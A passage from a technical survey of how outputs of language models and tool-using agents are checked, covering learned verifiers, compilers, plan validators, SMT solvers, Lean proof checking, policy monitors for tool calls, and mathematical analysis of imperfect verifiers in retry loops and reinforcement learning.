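The third step uses cross-entropy over the text of the record, with one exception. If τᵢ is the i-th piece of the record and the o's are the outputs of the Python interpreter, the loss is:

L = −Σ log P(τᵢ | all earlier pieces), summed over every τᵢ that is not an o

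The interpreter writes these outputs, so the model should learn to read them rather than invent them. The filter in the second step can let flawed checks through, because with only two possible verdicts, one can match the label by luck. A faulty solution can reach the right number in GSM8K in the same way.

In the main test, a separate model wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and each verifier picked one. The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen solution was right. MATH500, Gaokao2023 and AIME24 contain harder problems than GSM8K.

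| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Verifier (4 billion parameters) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a step checker (7 billion) | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| INF-ORM, an outcome checker (70 billion) | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |

The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 25.2 percentage points over the best outcome checker. That figure comes from a comparison on MATH500 with an 8-billion-parameter outcome checker that scored 53.8%. The gain over the step checker is 8.8 points, and the step checker does better on GSM8K. On AIME24, the lead over the step checker is two of the 30 problems.

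The comparison with the prompted judge is the most informative because the checker and the judge use the same underlying model. The gain of 6.6 points on MATH500 reflects the combined effect of the two roles, the code and the training. In separate tests, the design without training beat the plain model by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023. Fine-tuning increased the gain, and reinforcement learning increased it further. The checker also outperformed the plain model when the checker had no access to Python.

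Zhang and colleagues also had a model revise its solutions using the checker's explanations. After one round, 84.2% of the MATH500 solutions were right, compared with 80.0% when the prompted judge supplied the explanations. After three rounds, the figures were 89.8% and 84.8%. More rounds did not always help. On AIME24, the success rate fell from 40.0% to 33.3% in the second round because the model replaced two correct solutions with wrong ones.

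The two agents together produce 8,349 tokens per candidate and take 323 seconds on the test hardware, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the plain model. At that rate, scoring 128 candidates for one problem takes more than a million tokens.

### What training adds to a prompted judge

A developer can set up a prompted judge in minutes, so a trained checker has to perform well enough to justify the work of labeling its training data. Liu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model reached 87.5% accuracy on their test set, compared with 57.9% for the general model of the same size. Much of this gap may come from how they built the test set. They removed easy cases, which they identified by agreement among three models, including this general model, so the remaining cases were hard for it by design. GPT-4.1, which took no part in the filtering, scored 81.1%.

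In tests by Chen and colleagues, the fine-tuned xVerify models had at most a very small advantage over GPT-4o prompted as a judge. On question sets that xVerify had not seen in training, GPT-4o judged 96.2% of responses correctly, the smallest xVerify model 95.5% and the best one 96.7%. When a reference answer is available, fine-tuning therefore mainly allows a small model to judge about as accurately as a large one. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the checker may have to judge millions of attempts and must stay in memory throughout training. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists this memory burden among the drawbacks of using a checker model.

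Training can also narrow a checker's abilities. Liu and colleagues tried two rival checkers, one of them xVerify, with a prompt from another benchmark, and both failed to follow its instructions at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark shares the name *VerifyBench* with the one by Yan and colleagues, found trained checkers more accurate than general models but also more likely to miss correct answers in unusual forms. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which step checkers typically failed on mathematics harder than their training problems, and did worse than general models with a suitable prompt.

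A fine-tuned checker can also be harder to update than a prompted judge when the task changes. If the shop starts to require a customer's confirmation, the developer can add a sentence to the prompted judge's instructions. A checker that learned the old policy from examples may need new examples, unless it was trained to read the policy as part of its input.

### Tasks without a written rule

Learned checkers are most valuable on work that people can judge but cannot reduce to a rule. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) presents a step checker for medical notes written by a language model. In one note, an invented treatment for a strained neck scored 0.0067. The plan for the same injury left out an MRI scan and scored 0.1066 for completeness. In the best note, every step scored above 0.5. These examples do not measure the checker's accuracy. However,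 a pattern or a database query could hardly have found the missing scan, because someone would first have to specify what every possible note should contain. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step checking to laboratory protocols in biology, and *PRO-Step* applies it to answers based on retrieved documents, where each step must be logical and supported by a passage.

Even a good learned checker can be wrong, because its verdict is a prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* contrasts this with a check that a program derives from the declared types of an operation's inputs and outputs. Such a check needs no labels and can be exhaustive, but it covers only what the types express. A learned checker may rely on signs that usually accompany correct work, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected when a small checker worked well with a much larger generator. They also found that results improved with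 up to 400 candidates per problem and then declined, the effect that Hariri and colleagues warn of.

A checker misses some errors because it shares them with the generator, since the two often descend from the same base model or learn from similar text. Chen and colleagues mention evidence that judges favour models from their own family, and they trained versions of xVerify from five model families to test how widely their method worked. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that step checkers pick up biases from imperfect labels and can fail on work unlike their training data.

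Tools remove only some of these shared errors. Python will correct a miscalculation, but if the checker misreads the question in the same way as the generator, it will use Python to run the wrong calculation. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on "my last order", meaning the last one to arrive, and both models take this to mean the last one placed. Every candidate refunds the wrong item and the checker accepts them all, so generating more candidates doesn't help. A program that compares the refunded item with the one the customer confirmed would catch the mistake, if the shop's software asks for that confirmation and records it.

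## How symbolic checkers work

A symbolic checker tests a candidate against a specification written beforehand in a language with exact rules, such as program code, logic or a planning language. It runs a fixed procedure and returns either a pass or a specific fault, such as a line number, an input that produces the wrong result, or an action whose required condition was false. A developer can confirm such a fault independently, which is harder with a learned checker's written explanation.

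A symbolic checker does not need a reference answer, because any candidate that meets the specification can pass. How much we can conclude from a pass depends on the checking procedure.

### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and reports lines that break the language's grammar. A type checker works out what kind of value each part of a program handles, such as text or a number, and checks whether every operation receives the kind it requires. If an agent writes code that passes the text "$54.04" to a refund function that takes a number, the type checker reports the line.

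In a language with a sound type system, a pass rules out this class of mistake in every run of the program, though the amount may still be wrong. Programmers can extend the check by defining narrower types. With separate types for dollars and cents, the checker would catch a program that refunds 5,404 dollars instead of 5,404 cents.

A similar check works on agents whose developers have mapped their possible steps in advance as a graph. AgentProof, a tool by Dantas and colleagues, extracts such graphs from four agent-building frameworks and tests them against rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. The method doesn't cover agents that choose their next step as they go, as most deployed agents do.

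### Unit tests and other checks by execution

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so passing it shows only that the code works for that input. Suppose a shop accepts returns up to 30 days after delivery, and an agent writes the function that enforces this. If the agent writes "fewer than 30 days" by mistake, tests with 12 and 45 days will both pass, but the function will refuse a return on day 30.

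A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) created false mathematical statements by dropping a condition from true theorems, then had models find counterexamples. For instance, dropping "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves "every prime is odd", which the number 2 disproves.

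A language model wrote a Python program for each statement. The program tests whether the proposed counterexample meets each remaining condition and whether the conclusion fails, and returns true or false for each. The median check took 132 milliseconds. Some programs use simplifications that could fail on other inputs, so one of the researchers judged 177 proposed counterexamples by hand and agreed with the programs on 173.

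### Plan validators

A plan validator simulates a plan in a formal model of the world. The model is often written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which defines each action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what changes). Starting from the initial state, the validator checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and repeats the process for each remaining action. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal. VAL is a program that does this for PDDL plans.

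*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) connected VAL to GPT-4 in Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time. In one instance, the blue block is on the table, with orange, red and yellow stacked on it in that order. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue.

GPT-4's first plan began by unstacking the red block from the orange block. This action has three preconditions: red is on orange, the hand is empty, and red is clear (nothing is on top of it). The first two were true, but the yellow block was on top of red. VAL rejected the plan at step 1 with a message that named the action and the unmet precondition. The system added this message to GPT-4's next prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a second plan.

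| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | True | Hand holds yellow, red is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | True | Yellow is on the table, hand is empty |
| 3 | Unstack red from orange | True | Hand holds red, orange is clear |
| 4 | Put down red | True | Red is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| 5 | Unstack orange from blue | True | Hand holds orange, blue is clear |
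| 6 | Stack orange on red | True | Orange is on red, so red is no longer clear |
| 7 | Pick up red | False, because red is not clear | None, since the plan fails here |

VAL again reported the action and the unmet precondition, but the agent's mistake came one step earlier, when it put orange on red instead of on the table. A validator finds the step that can't be executed, which isn't always the step that needs to change.

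All ten actions in GPT-4's seventh plan were legal, but they stacked the yellow block on red and red on orange. VAL had no illegal action to report, so it returned the unmet goal conditions. The first six actions were fine, but the last four should have put yellow on blue and then red on yellow. Newer models plan much better than GPT-4 did, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that they perform about as well as specialised planning programs.

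A pass from VAL means that the plan leads from the stated initial state to the stated goal in the planning model. It does not cover anything the planning model leaves out, such as a block that is too heavy for the hand.

### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true at the same time. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers handle formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and operations on other kinds of data. The solver returns "satisfiable" with a set of values that works, or "unsatisfiable" if none exists. On hard problems it may run out of time or return "unknown", which lowers its coverage.

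A solver can test whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules and known facts. If the conclusion follows, the rules and facts cannot all be true while it is false. The developer therefore gives the solver the rules, the facts and the negation of the conclusion, and the solver checks whether they can all be true together.

For the refund, let A mean that the order has arrived, C that the customer has confirmed the return, d the number of days since delivery, and R that the refund is allowed. Suppose the shop has two rules:

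- (A and C and d ≤ 30) → R: a refund is allowed if the order has arrived, the customer has confirmed, and at most 30 days have passed.
- R → C: a refund is allowed only if the customer has confirmed.

The records show that the order arrived 12 days ago, so A is true and d = 12. If they also show that the customer confirmed, C is true. The developer adds "not R". The first rule makes R true, which contradicts "not R", so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the refund follows from the rules.

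If the records contain nothing about confirmation, the solver can set both C and R to false without breaking either rule. It returns "satisfiable" with those values, from which the developer can see that the missing fact is the confirmation. A second query, with R in place of "not R", shows whether the rules forbid the refund or leave it open.

| Customer's confirmation | Can the rules and facts hold with "not R"? | Can they hold with R? | Result |
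|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | No | Yes | The refund follows from the rules |
| Unknown | Yes, if C is false | Yes, if C is true | The rules and facts do not settle it |
| Recorded as absent | Yes | No | The rules forbid the refund |

This works only if the rules are consistent. If they contradict each other, no values satisfy them, so the first query returns "unsatisfiable" whatever the conclusion is, and every refund appears to follow from the rules. A developer should therefore check that the rules and facts are satisfiable on their own before running that query.

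A solver can also cover inputs that nobody thought to test. For the return function above, the developer can ask whether any whole number of days makes "d < 30" and "d ≤ 30" give different results. The solver returns d = 30. If the agent had written the correct condition, the solver would return "unsatisfiable", which would prove that the function matches the rule for every possible number of days. The proof applies only to the model given to the solver, so it would not reveal that the shop's real limit is 14 days.

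*MANTRA* (2026) applies this method to sequences of tool calls. It uses the Z3 solver to compare a set of checks with a model of how the tools work. One check requires a warehouse agent to call the inventory tool before it assigns a picker. If the checks and the model conflict, Z3 returns a sequence of calls that shows the conflict. Z3 only considers sequences up to a fixed length, so it misses conflicts that need a longer sequence.

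### Proof assistants

Many mathematical statements are too hard for a solver to settle by search. A proof assistant instead checks a proof that a person or a model supplies. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Users write a statement in code, such as "every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor", along with a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. If the proof passes, the statement as written in code follows from Lean's axioms. A statement can still be true when its proof fails, because a different proof might work.

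This guarantee also requires a kernel without bugs that would let it accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, with a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

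Kernel checking now works on a very large scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the formal statement is only about one line. It requires that, for the Riemann zeta function ζ and any complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

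Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof, which Sutherland noted was not a rejection.

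The community also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it exactly. The community certified the proof the day after its release. Because the kernels checked the proof, people only had to understand the statement and its definitions to trust the result, without reading 17 million lines.

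### Monitors that check tool calls against a policy

A policy monitor checks each tool call against coded rules before the call runs. *interwhen* (2026) gives an example from the shop in *τ²-bench*, whose policy requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment source. A language model turns this rule into a function that compares the payment source with the refund's destination, and the system runs the function whenever the agent tries to cancel an order.

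*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the benchmark's policies into Datalog, a language for deriving facts from rules. The shop's rules depend on the state of the system, while some of the airline's rules depend on the conversation, such as the customer's stated reason for cancelling. A monitor can apply such a rule perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict if the program that reads the conversation misinterprets the reason.

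A pass means that a single call complies with the coded rules, given the state the monitor can observe. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $100 per customer per day, but its monitor compares only each call's amount with the limit. Two $60 refunds to the same customer on the same day would both pass. To enforce the rule, the monitor has to keep a running total. Dantas and colleagues found that existing monitors offer guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

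Some monitors act while the model is still writing a tool call, rather than only blocking calls. Agent-C, which the survey also describes, runs a solver during this step to keep the model from writing a call that breaks the rules. The rules can govern the order of calls, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account.

### The gap between intention and specification

A mistake in the specification can make any of these verdicts useless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how easily this happens. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A Lean version that allows any natural number for a, b and c is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This version still looks right and compiles without errors.

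That mistake would be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because candidates can pass it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that the code passed Lean could easily assume so.

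Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. To read the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematician has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because its definitions were already in Mathlib.

For agents, the specification often starts as ordinary language, and a model translates it. Dantas and colleagues regard this translation as the main bottleneck in verifying agents' plans. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but its translation had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A plan validator would accept most of the faulty translations as input and could certify a plan for the wrong problem, which Dantas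 and colleagues call false assurance.

These figures are a poor guide to current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. They also come from a narrow test. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains and takes the description of the actions as given. Widening the test is difficult because it needs an automatic way to compare meanings. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could compare meanings in domains such as Blocksworld, but only structure in others, including logistics. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study of open-ended tasks with a semantic error rate below 10%.

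Policies for tool-using agents have the same problem. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system that enforces formal rules on agents, reports that formalising the policies took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. The paper's own audit of its results found that some rules had been encoded wrongly and others left out.

Errors like these can also distort an evaluation. A monitor blocks every call that breaks its own rules, so counting violations by those rules would give a perfect score even if they left out half of the policy. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, avoids this by counting violations with separate, handwritten rules, 16 for an airline and 11 for a shop. The handwritten rules were also incomplete at first, and the researchers added two after an audit.

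In one version of *interwhen*, a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean and a proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof rules out coding errors in the checker, but it does not show that the specification matches the original policy. If the model misreads a rule when writing the specification, the proof will not reveal the mistake.

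### Testing whether two statements mean the same

If a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can compare a new translation with it. Proving that each statement implies the other is a more natural test than token matching, which would reject translations that differ only in variable names, order or definitions.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this test accepts too many pairs. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both true, so in logic each implies the other. A prover can establish both implications by proving each statement separately. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs, so the test gets worse as provers improve.

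SemantEq instead requires a chain of small steps that turns each statement into the other. It allows four kinds of step:

- **Logical rearrangement:** for example, changing "A and B" to "B and A".
- **Rewriting:** replacing an expression with another that the library states is equal or equivalent, such as x + y with y + x.
- **Change of variables:** adding an unused variable, or putting a specific value in place of a general one.
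- **Structural weakening:** for example, dropping one of two joined claims or adding a condition.

The last two can lose part of the meaning, so the method requires a chain of allowed steps from the original claim to the translation and another chain back. If a translation leaves out half of the claim, weakening leads from the original to the translation, but no allowed step should restore the missing half.

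Li and colleagues tested a search program based on these rules on 1,303 human-labelled pairs of mathematical statements. The program accepted none of the 832 pairs with different meanings, while an earlier tool, BEq+, accepted eight. However, it found chains for only 51% of the pairs labelled equivalent, while BEq+ accepted 49%. After Li and colleagues corrected 102 labels, the figures rose to 66% and 62%.

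They then had a language model write the proofs and a second program audit every step. This method certified up to 81% of 407 equivalent pairs. The model's proofs also compiled in both directions for about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt, but the audit rejected all of these pairs. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection of pairs favoured rejection. Li and colleagues had reviewed the labels of 88 of the pairs because their own tools had failed to accept them.

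SemantEq helps most when a benchmark or a large formalisation project supplies a trusted reference. If the reference contains an error, a translation with the same error will pass. An agent that has translated a user's request usually has no reference, so someone still has to read the formal version and decide whether it captures what the user wanted.

### Tasks without a usable specification

Some requests cannot be expressed in the chosen formal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, more than half of them by people with no experience of PDDL modelling. The researchers chose the set so that PDDL can express exactly half of the goals. A translator therefore also has to decline the other half, since a valid formula for any of them would have the wrong meaning. A richer language might express some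 of the goals that PDDL cannot.

Other rules are vague in any language. *interwhen* gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A developer could replace the first with a two-minute limit, which a program can check easily. But an agent that could have answered in five seconds would then pass even if it waited almost two minutes.

The hardest cases are questions about the open world, such as whether a news report is true, what illness a patient has or how a court would apply the law. Yin argues that no formal system covers such questions as a whole, although a program can check the parts that have explicit rules. For instance, a program can confirm that a prescribed dose is below a stated limit, but not that the patient has the illness the drug is meant to treat.

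## Mathematical results on imperfect verifiers

Under simple assumptions, a verifier's two error rates are enough to calculate how accurate an agent will be if the verifier decides when the agent stops, and how strongly the verdicts will influence a model in training. The calculations use only these error rates, so they are the same for all three families of verifier.

### The retry loop

In the simplest loop, the agent makes an attempt and starts afresh after every rejection until the verifier accepts. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, a the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts (one minus the false rejection rate), and f the false acceptance rate. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The loop therefore ends on any given attempt with probability s:

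s = pa + (1 − p)f

Rejected attempts never leave the loop, so the probability that the final answer is correct is the correct part of s divided by the whole:

accuracy = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

This is the verifier's precision. The first attempt always happens, and the loop then starts again with probability 1 − s, so the average number of attempts, n, satisfies n = 1 + (1 − s)n. This gives n = 1/s.

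*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the accuracy formula in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The odds are p/(1 − p) before the check, and acceptance multiplies them by a/f. For the refund verifier from the first section, this factor is 90%/20%, or 4.5, which raises the odds from 1.5 (60% correct) to 6.75 (87% correct). This matches the precision calculated in that section. If a = f, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged, so retrying does not improve accuracy.

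In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for two verifiers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A rule-based check rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so a = 0.896 and f = 0. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so a = 0.838 and f = 0.336. The table shows what the formulas give for these rates.

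| Chance that an attempt is correct | Rule: accuracy | Rule: average attempts | LLM verifier: accuracy | LLM verifier: average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 1.4 | 91% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 100% | 2.8 | 62% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 100% | 11.2 | 22% | 2.6 |

On hard problems, the LLM verifier ends the loop much sooner, but mostly by accepting wrong answers. Limiting attempts does not fix this. With at most five attempts and p = 10%, the rule yields a correct answer 37% of the time and no answer otherwise. The LLM verifier yields a correct answer 20% of the time, a wrong one 71% of the time and none 9% of the time. It produces fewer correct answers because an early false acceptance often ends the loop before a correct attempt occurs.

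The rule relied on the reference answer, which an agent at work usually lacks, so the comparison does not mean that an agent should use the rule. A rate of zero in one test also does not guarantee zero in others, as Xin's off-by-one errors on large numbers showed.

### Attempts that are not independent

The formulas assume that every attempt is an independent draw with the same p. Averaging p over easy and hard tasks breaks this assumption. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

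Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have p = 70% and half have p = 10%. The average is 40%, for which the table gives the LLM verifier an accuracy of 62%. Calculating the accuracy for each half and averaging the two results gives only 54%. Under the rule, the average number of attempts is 6.4, not 2.8.

The loop also tends to end early on easy tasks, which leaves harder tasks for later attempts. With the same mixture, 62% of the answers that the LLM verifier accepts on the first attempt are correct, but only 29% of those it accepts on the fifth. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the agent should give up at some point. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl et al. (2026) found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

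If an agent cannot do a task at all, each retry is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the probability of at least one mistaken acceptance in m attempts as 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ, where f is the verifier's false-acceptance rate. At the LLM verifier's rate, this probability is 71% for three attempts and over 99.9% for twenty. These figures are too low if the agent uses the verifier's feedback to write wrong answers that look better.

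### Repairing work instead of starting again

Many agents revise a rejected attempt rather than discard it. This can do harm, because a mistaken rejection may lead the agent to spoil correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models it with two further rates. Let r be the share of correctly rejected steps that the agent then repairs, and b the share of wrongly rejected steps that it breaks. After one round of checking, a step is correct with probability:

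p′ = p(1 − (1 − a)b) + (1 − p)(1 − f)r

The first term is the correct work that survives, and the second is the wrong work that the verifier catches and the agent fixes. Checking helps only if repairs outnumber breakages, which means (1 − p)(1 − f)r > p(1 − a)b.

If r and b are both one half for the refund verifier, an agent that is right 60% of the time improves to 73%. An agent that is right 95% of the time falls to 92%, because it has few errors to fix and much correct work to lose. Over a job of ten such steps that must all be right, this second agent's success rate drops from 60% to 45%. The loop lowers accuracy for any agent that is right more than 89% of the time, so it can become harmful when a developer upgrades the agent's model but keeps the old verifier.

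### The ceiling on heavy resampling

A fine-tuned checker usually returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both a and f, so the loop takes longer. Even with many attempts, a strict threshold does not necessarily give almost perfect answers.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this depends on how the verifier behaves as false acceptances approach zero. They use the ROC curve, which plots a against f at every threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the verifier is so strict that it accepts almost nothing, to the top right corner, where it accepts everything and both rates are 1.

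Accuracy depends on the ratio a/f, and near the bottom left corner this ratio approaches the slope of the curve. If the slope at that corner is m, accuracy on a single task approaches:

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With p = 10%, a slope of 10 gives a ceiling of 53%, and a slope of 100 gives 92%. The ceiling disappears only if the slope is infinite or if some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one. In the second case, the threshold can exclude all wrong answers and the loop can still finish. If a few wrong candidates score as high as the best correct ones, further attempts eventually stop helping.

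Small trials cannot reveal the ceiling because their loose thresholds put them at the other end of the curve. The next table shows two hypothetical verifiers on a task with p = 10%.

| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, loose threshold | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2.8 |
| B, loose threshold | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2.8 |
| A, strict threshold | 30% | 1% | 77% | 26 |
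| B, strict threshold | 9.75% | 3.25% | 25% | 26 |

A developer who tested only the loose threshold could not tell A from B. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that almost any set of results up to a fixed budget is consistent with one verifier whose accuracy rises to 100% beyond that budget and another whose accuracy falls to zero. If the developer also knows that the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always makes a candidate at least as likely to be correct, they can rule out a fall in accuracy. Accuracy could still stop rising immediately or climb to 100%.

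Best-of-N selection has the same ceiling on a given task. With two candidates, its accuracy depends only on p and on how often a correct candidate outscores a wrong one, so verifiers that match on this measure give the same accuracy for a given p. Dorner and colleagues also prove that more candidates can reduce accuracy on a task only if the curve is not concave. Unusually high scores for some wrong solutions could explain the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

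Experiments with Qwen and Llama models agree with the theory. Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of a few questions, estimated the curves and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers up to N = 3, then diverged. Across the GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples but differed clearly with more. It is therefore best to measure a verifier at the threshold and number of attempts that the agent will use. At a strict threshold, this takes many labelled wrong candidates because false acceptances are rare.

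### How random errors scale the training signal

In training, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if the verifier rejects it. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. It then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

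The average reward is s = pa + (1 − p)f, the same quantity as in the retry loop. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of attempt gives:

- correct attempt: a − s = (1 − p)(a − f)
- wrong attempt: f − s = −p(a − f)

Both results contain the factor a − f, called J or Youden's index. Because a is 1 minus the false rejection rate, J equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect verifier has J = 1, so random errors multiply the training signal by J relative to a perfect verifier's. On MATH-500, J was 0.896 for the rule and 0.502 for the LLM verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO adds a further factor because it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

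Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to model how p changes during training. If η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then:

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- **J above zero:** p rises towards 1. Errors slow the learning but do not change where it ends.
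- **J at zero:** the verifier accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often, so p has no systematic tendency to change.
- **J below zero:** the verifier accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones, and p falls towards 0.

If p starts at exactly zero, it stays there even with a perfect verifier, because there are no correct attempts to reinforce. The mathematical model also assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original LLM. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J. In one test on small Qwen models, extra compute did not close the gap that noisy rewards had caused (*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*).

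J also determines whether a retry loop helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the agent's accuracy. With the formulas above, this gain equals p(1 − p)J/s, which is positive whenever J is positive.

The size of the gain from retrying depends on the ratio of a to f, while the basic training signal depends on their difference, J. In the table of invented verifiers, verifier A has J = 0.6 at the loose threshold and 0.29 at the strict one, yet the strict threshold gives far more accurate answers. A threshold that works well in an agent's loop may therefore work poorly for training, where a very strict verifier leaves many groups with no accepted attempt to learn from.

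### Is checking easier than solving?

Many designs use one language model to solve a task and the same or a similar model to check the result. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, trace the optimism about such designs to an idea from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. For problems in the class NP, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but finding a solution may take far longer.

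In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. With 20 points and three colours, there are about 3.5 billion possible colourings. To check one, a program only has to look at the connections, of which there are at most 190. Some methods of finding a valid colouring are much faster than trying every possibility, but no known method is fast on all large networks.

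Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, objects that this fact "doesn't seem particularly relevant for LLMs". In Kambhampati's view, a language model produces likely text, by what he calls approximate retrieval, both when it solves a problem and when it checks a solution. It does not run a search to solve the problem or go through the connections to check the solution. The number of steps an algorithm would need therefore does not affect how often the model's verdict is right. The objection does not apply when a separate program does the checking, as Kambhampati recommends.

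The complexity argument carries over only if the task has a short checking procedure and the model follows it with few mistakes. Many tasks have no such procedure. For example, someone who doesn't know a country's capital has to find it out before they can check an answer. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that verification helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku than on factual recall. The refund falls between these, because checking it means looking up the same order and policy that the agent used.

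Kambhampati's objection depends on the claim that a model's verdicts come from the same approximate recall as its solutions, even when it writes out each step of the check. This claim was easier to defend for GPT-4 than for current models, some of which plan about as well as specialised programs. However, greater skill at solving does not show that checking is easier than solving, because a model may improve at both or mainly at solving. Experiments are needed to determine how well a given model checks its own work. An agent can avoid much of the dispute by writing the check as code and running it, although it may write the wrong check.

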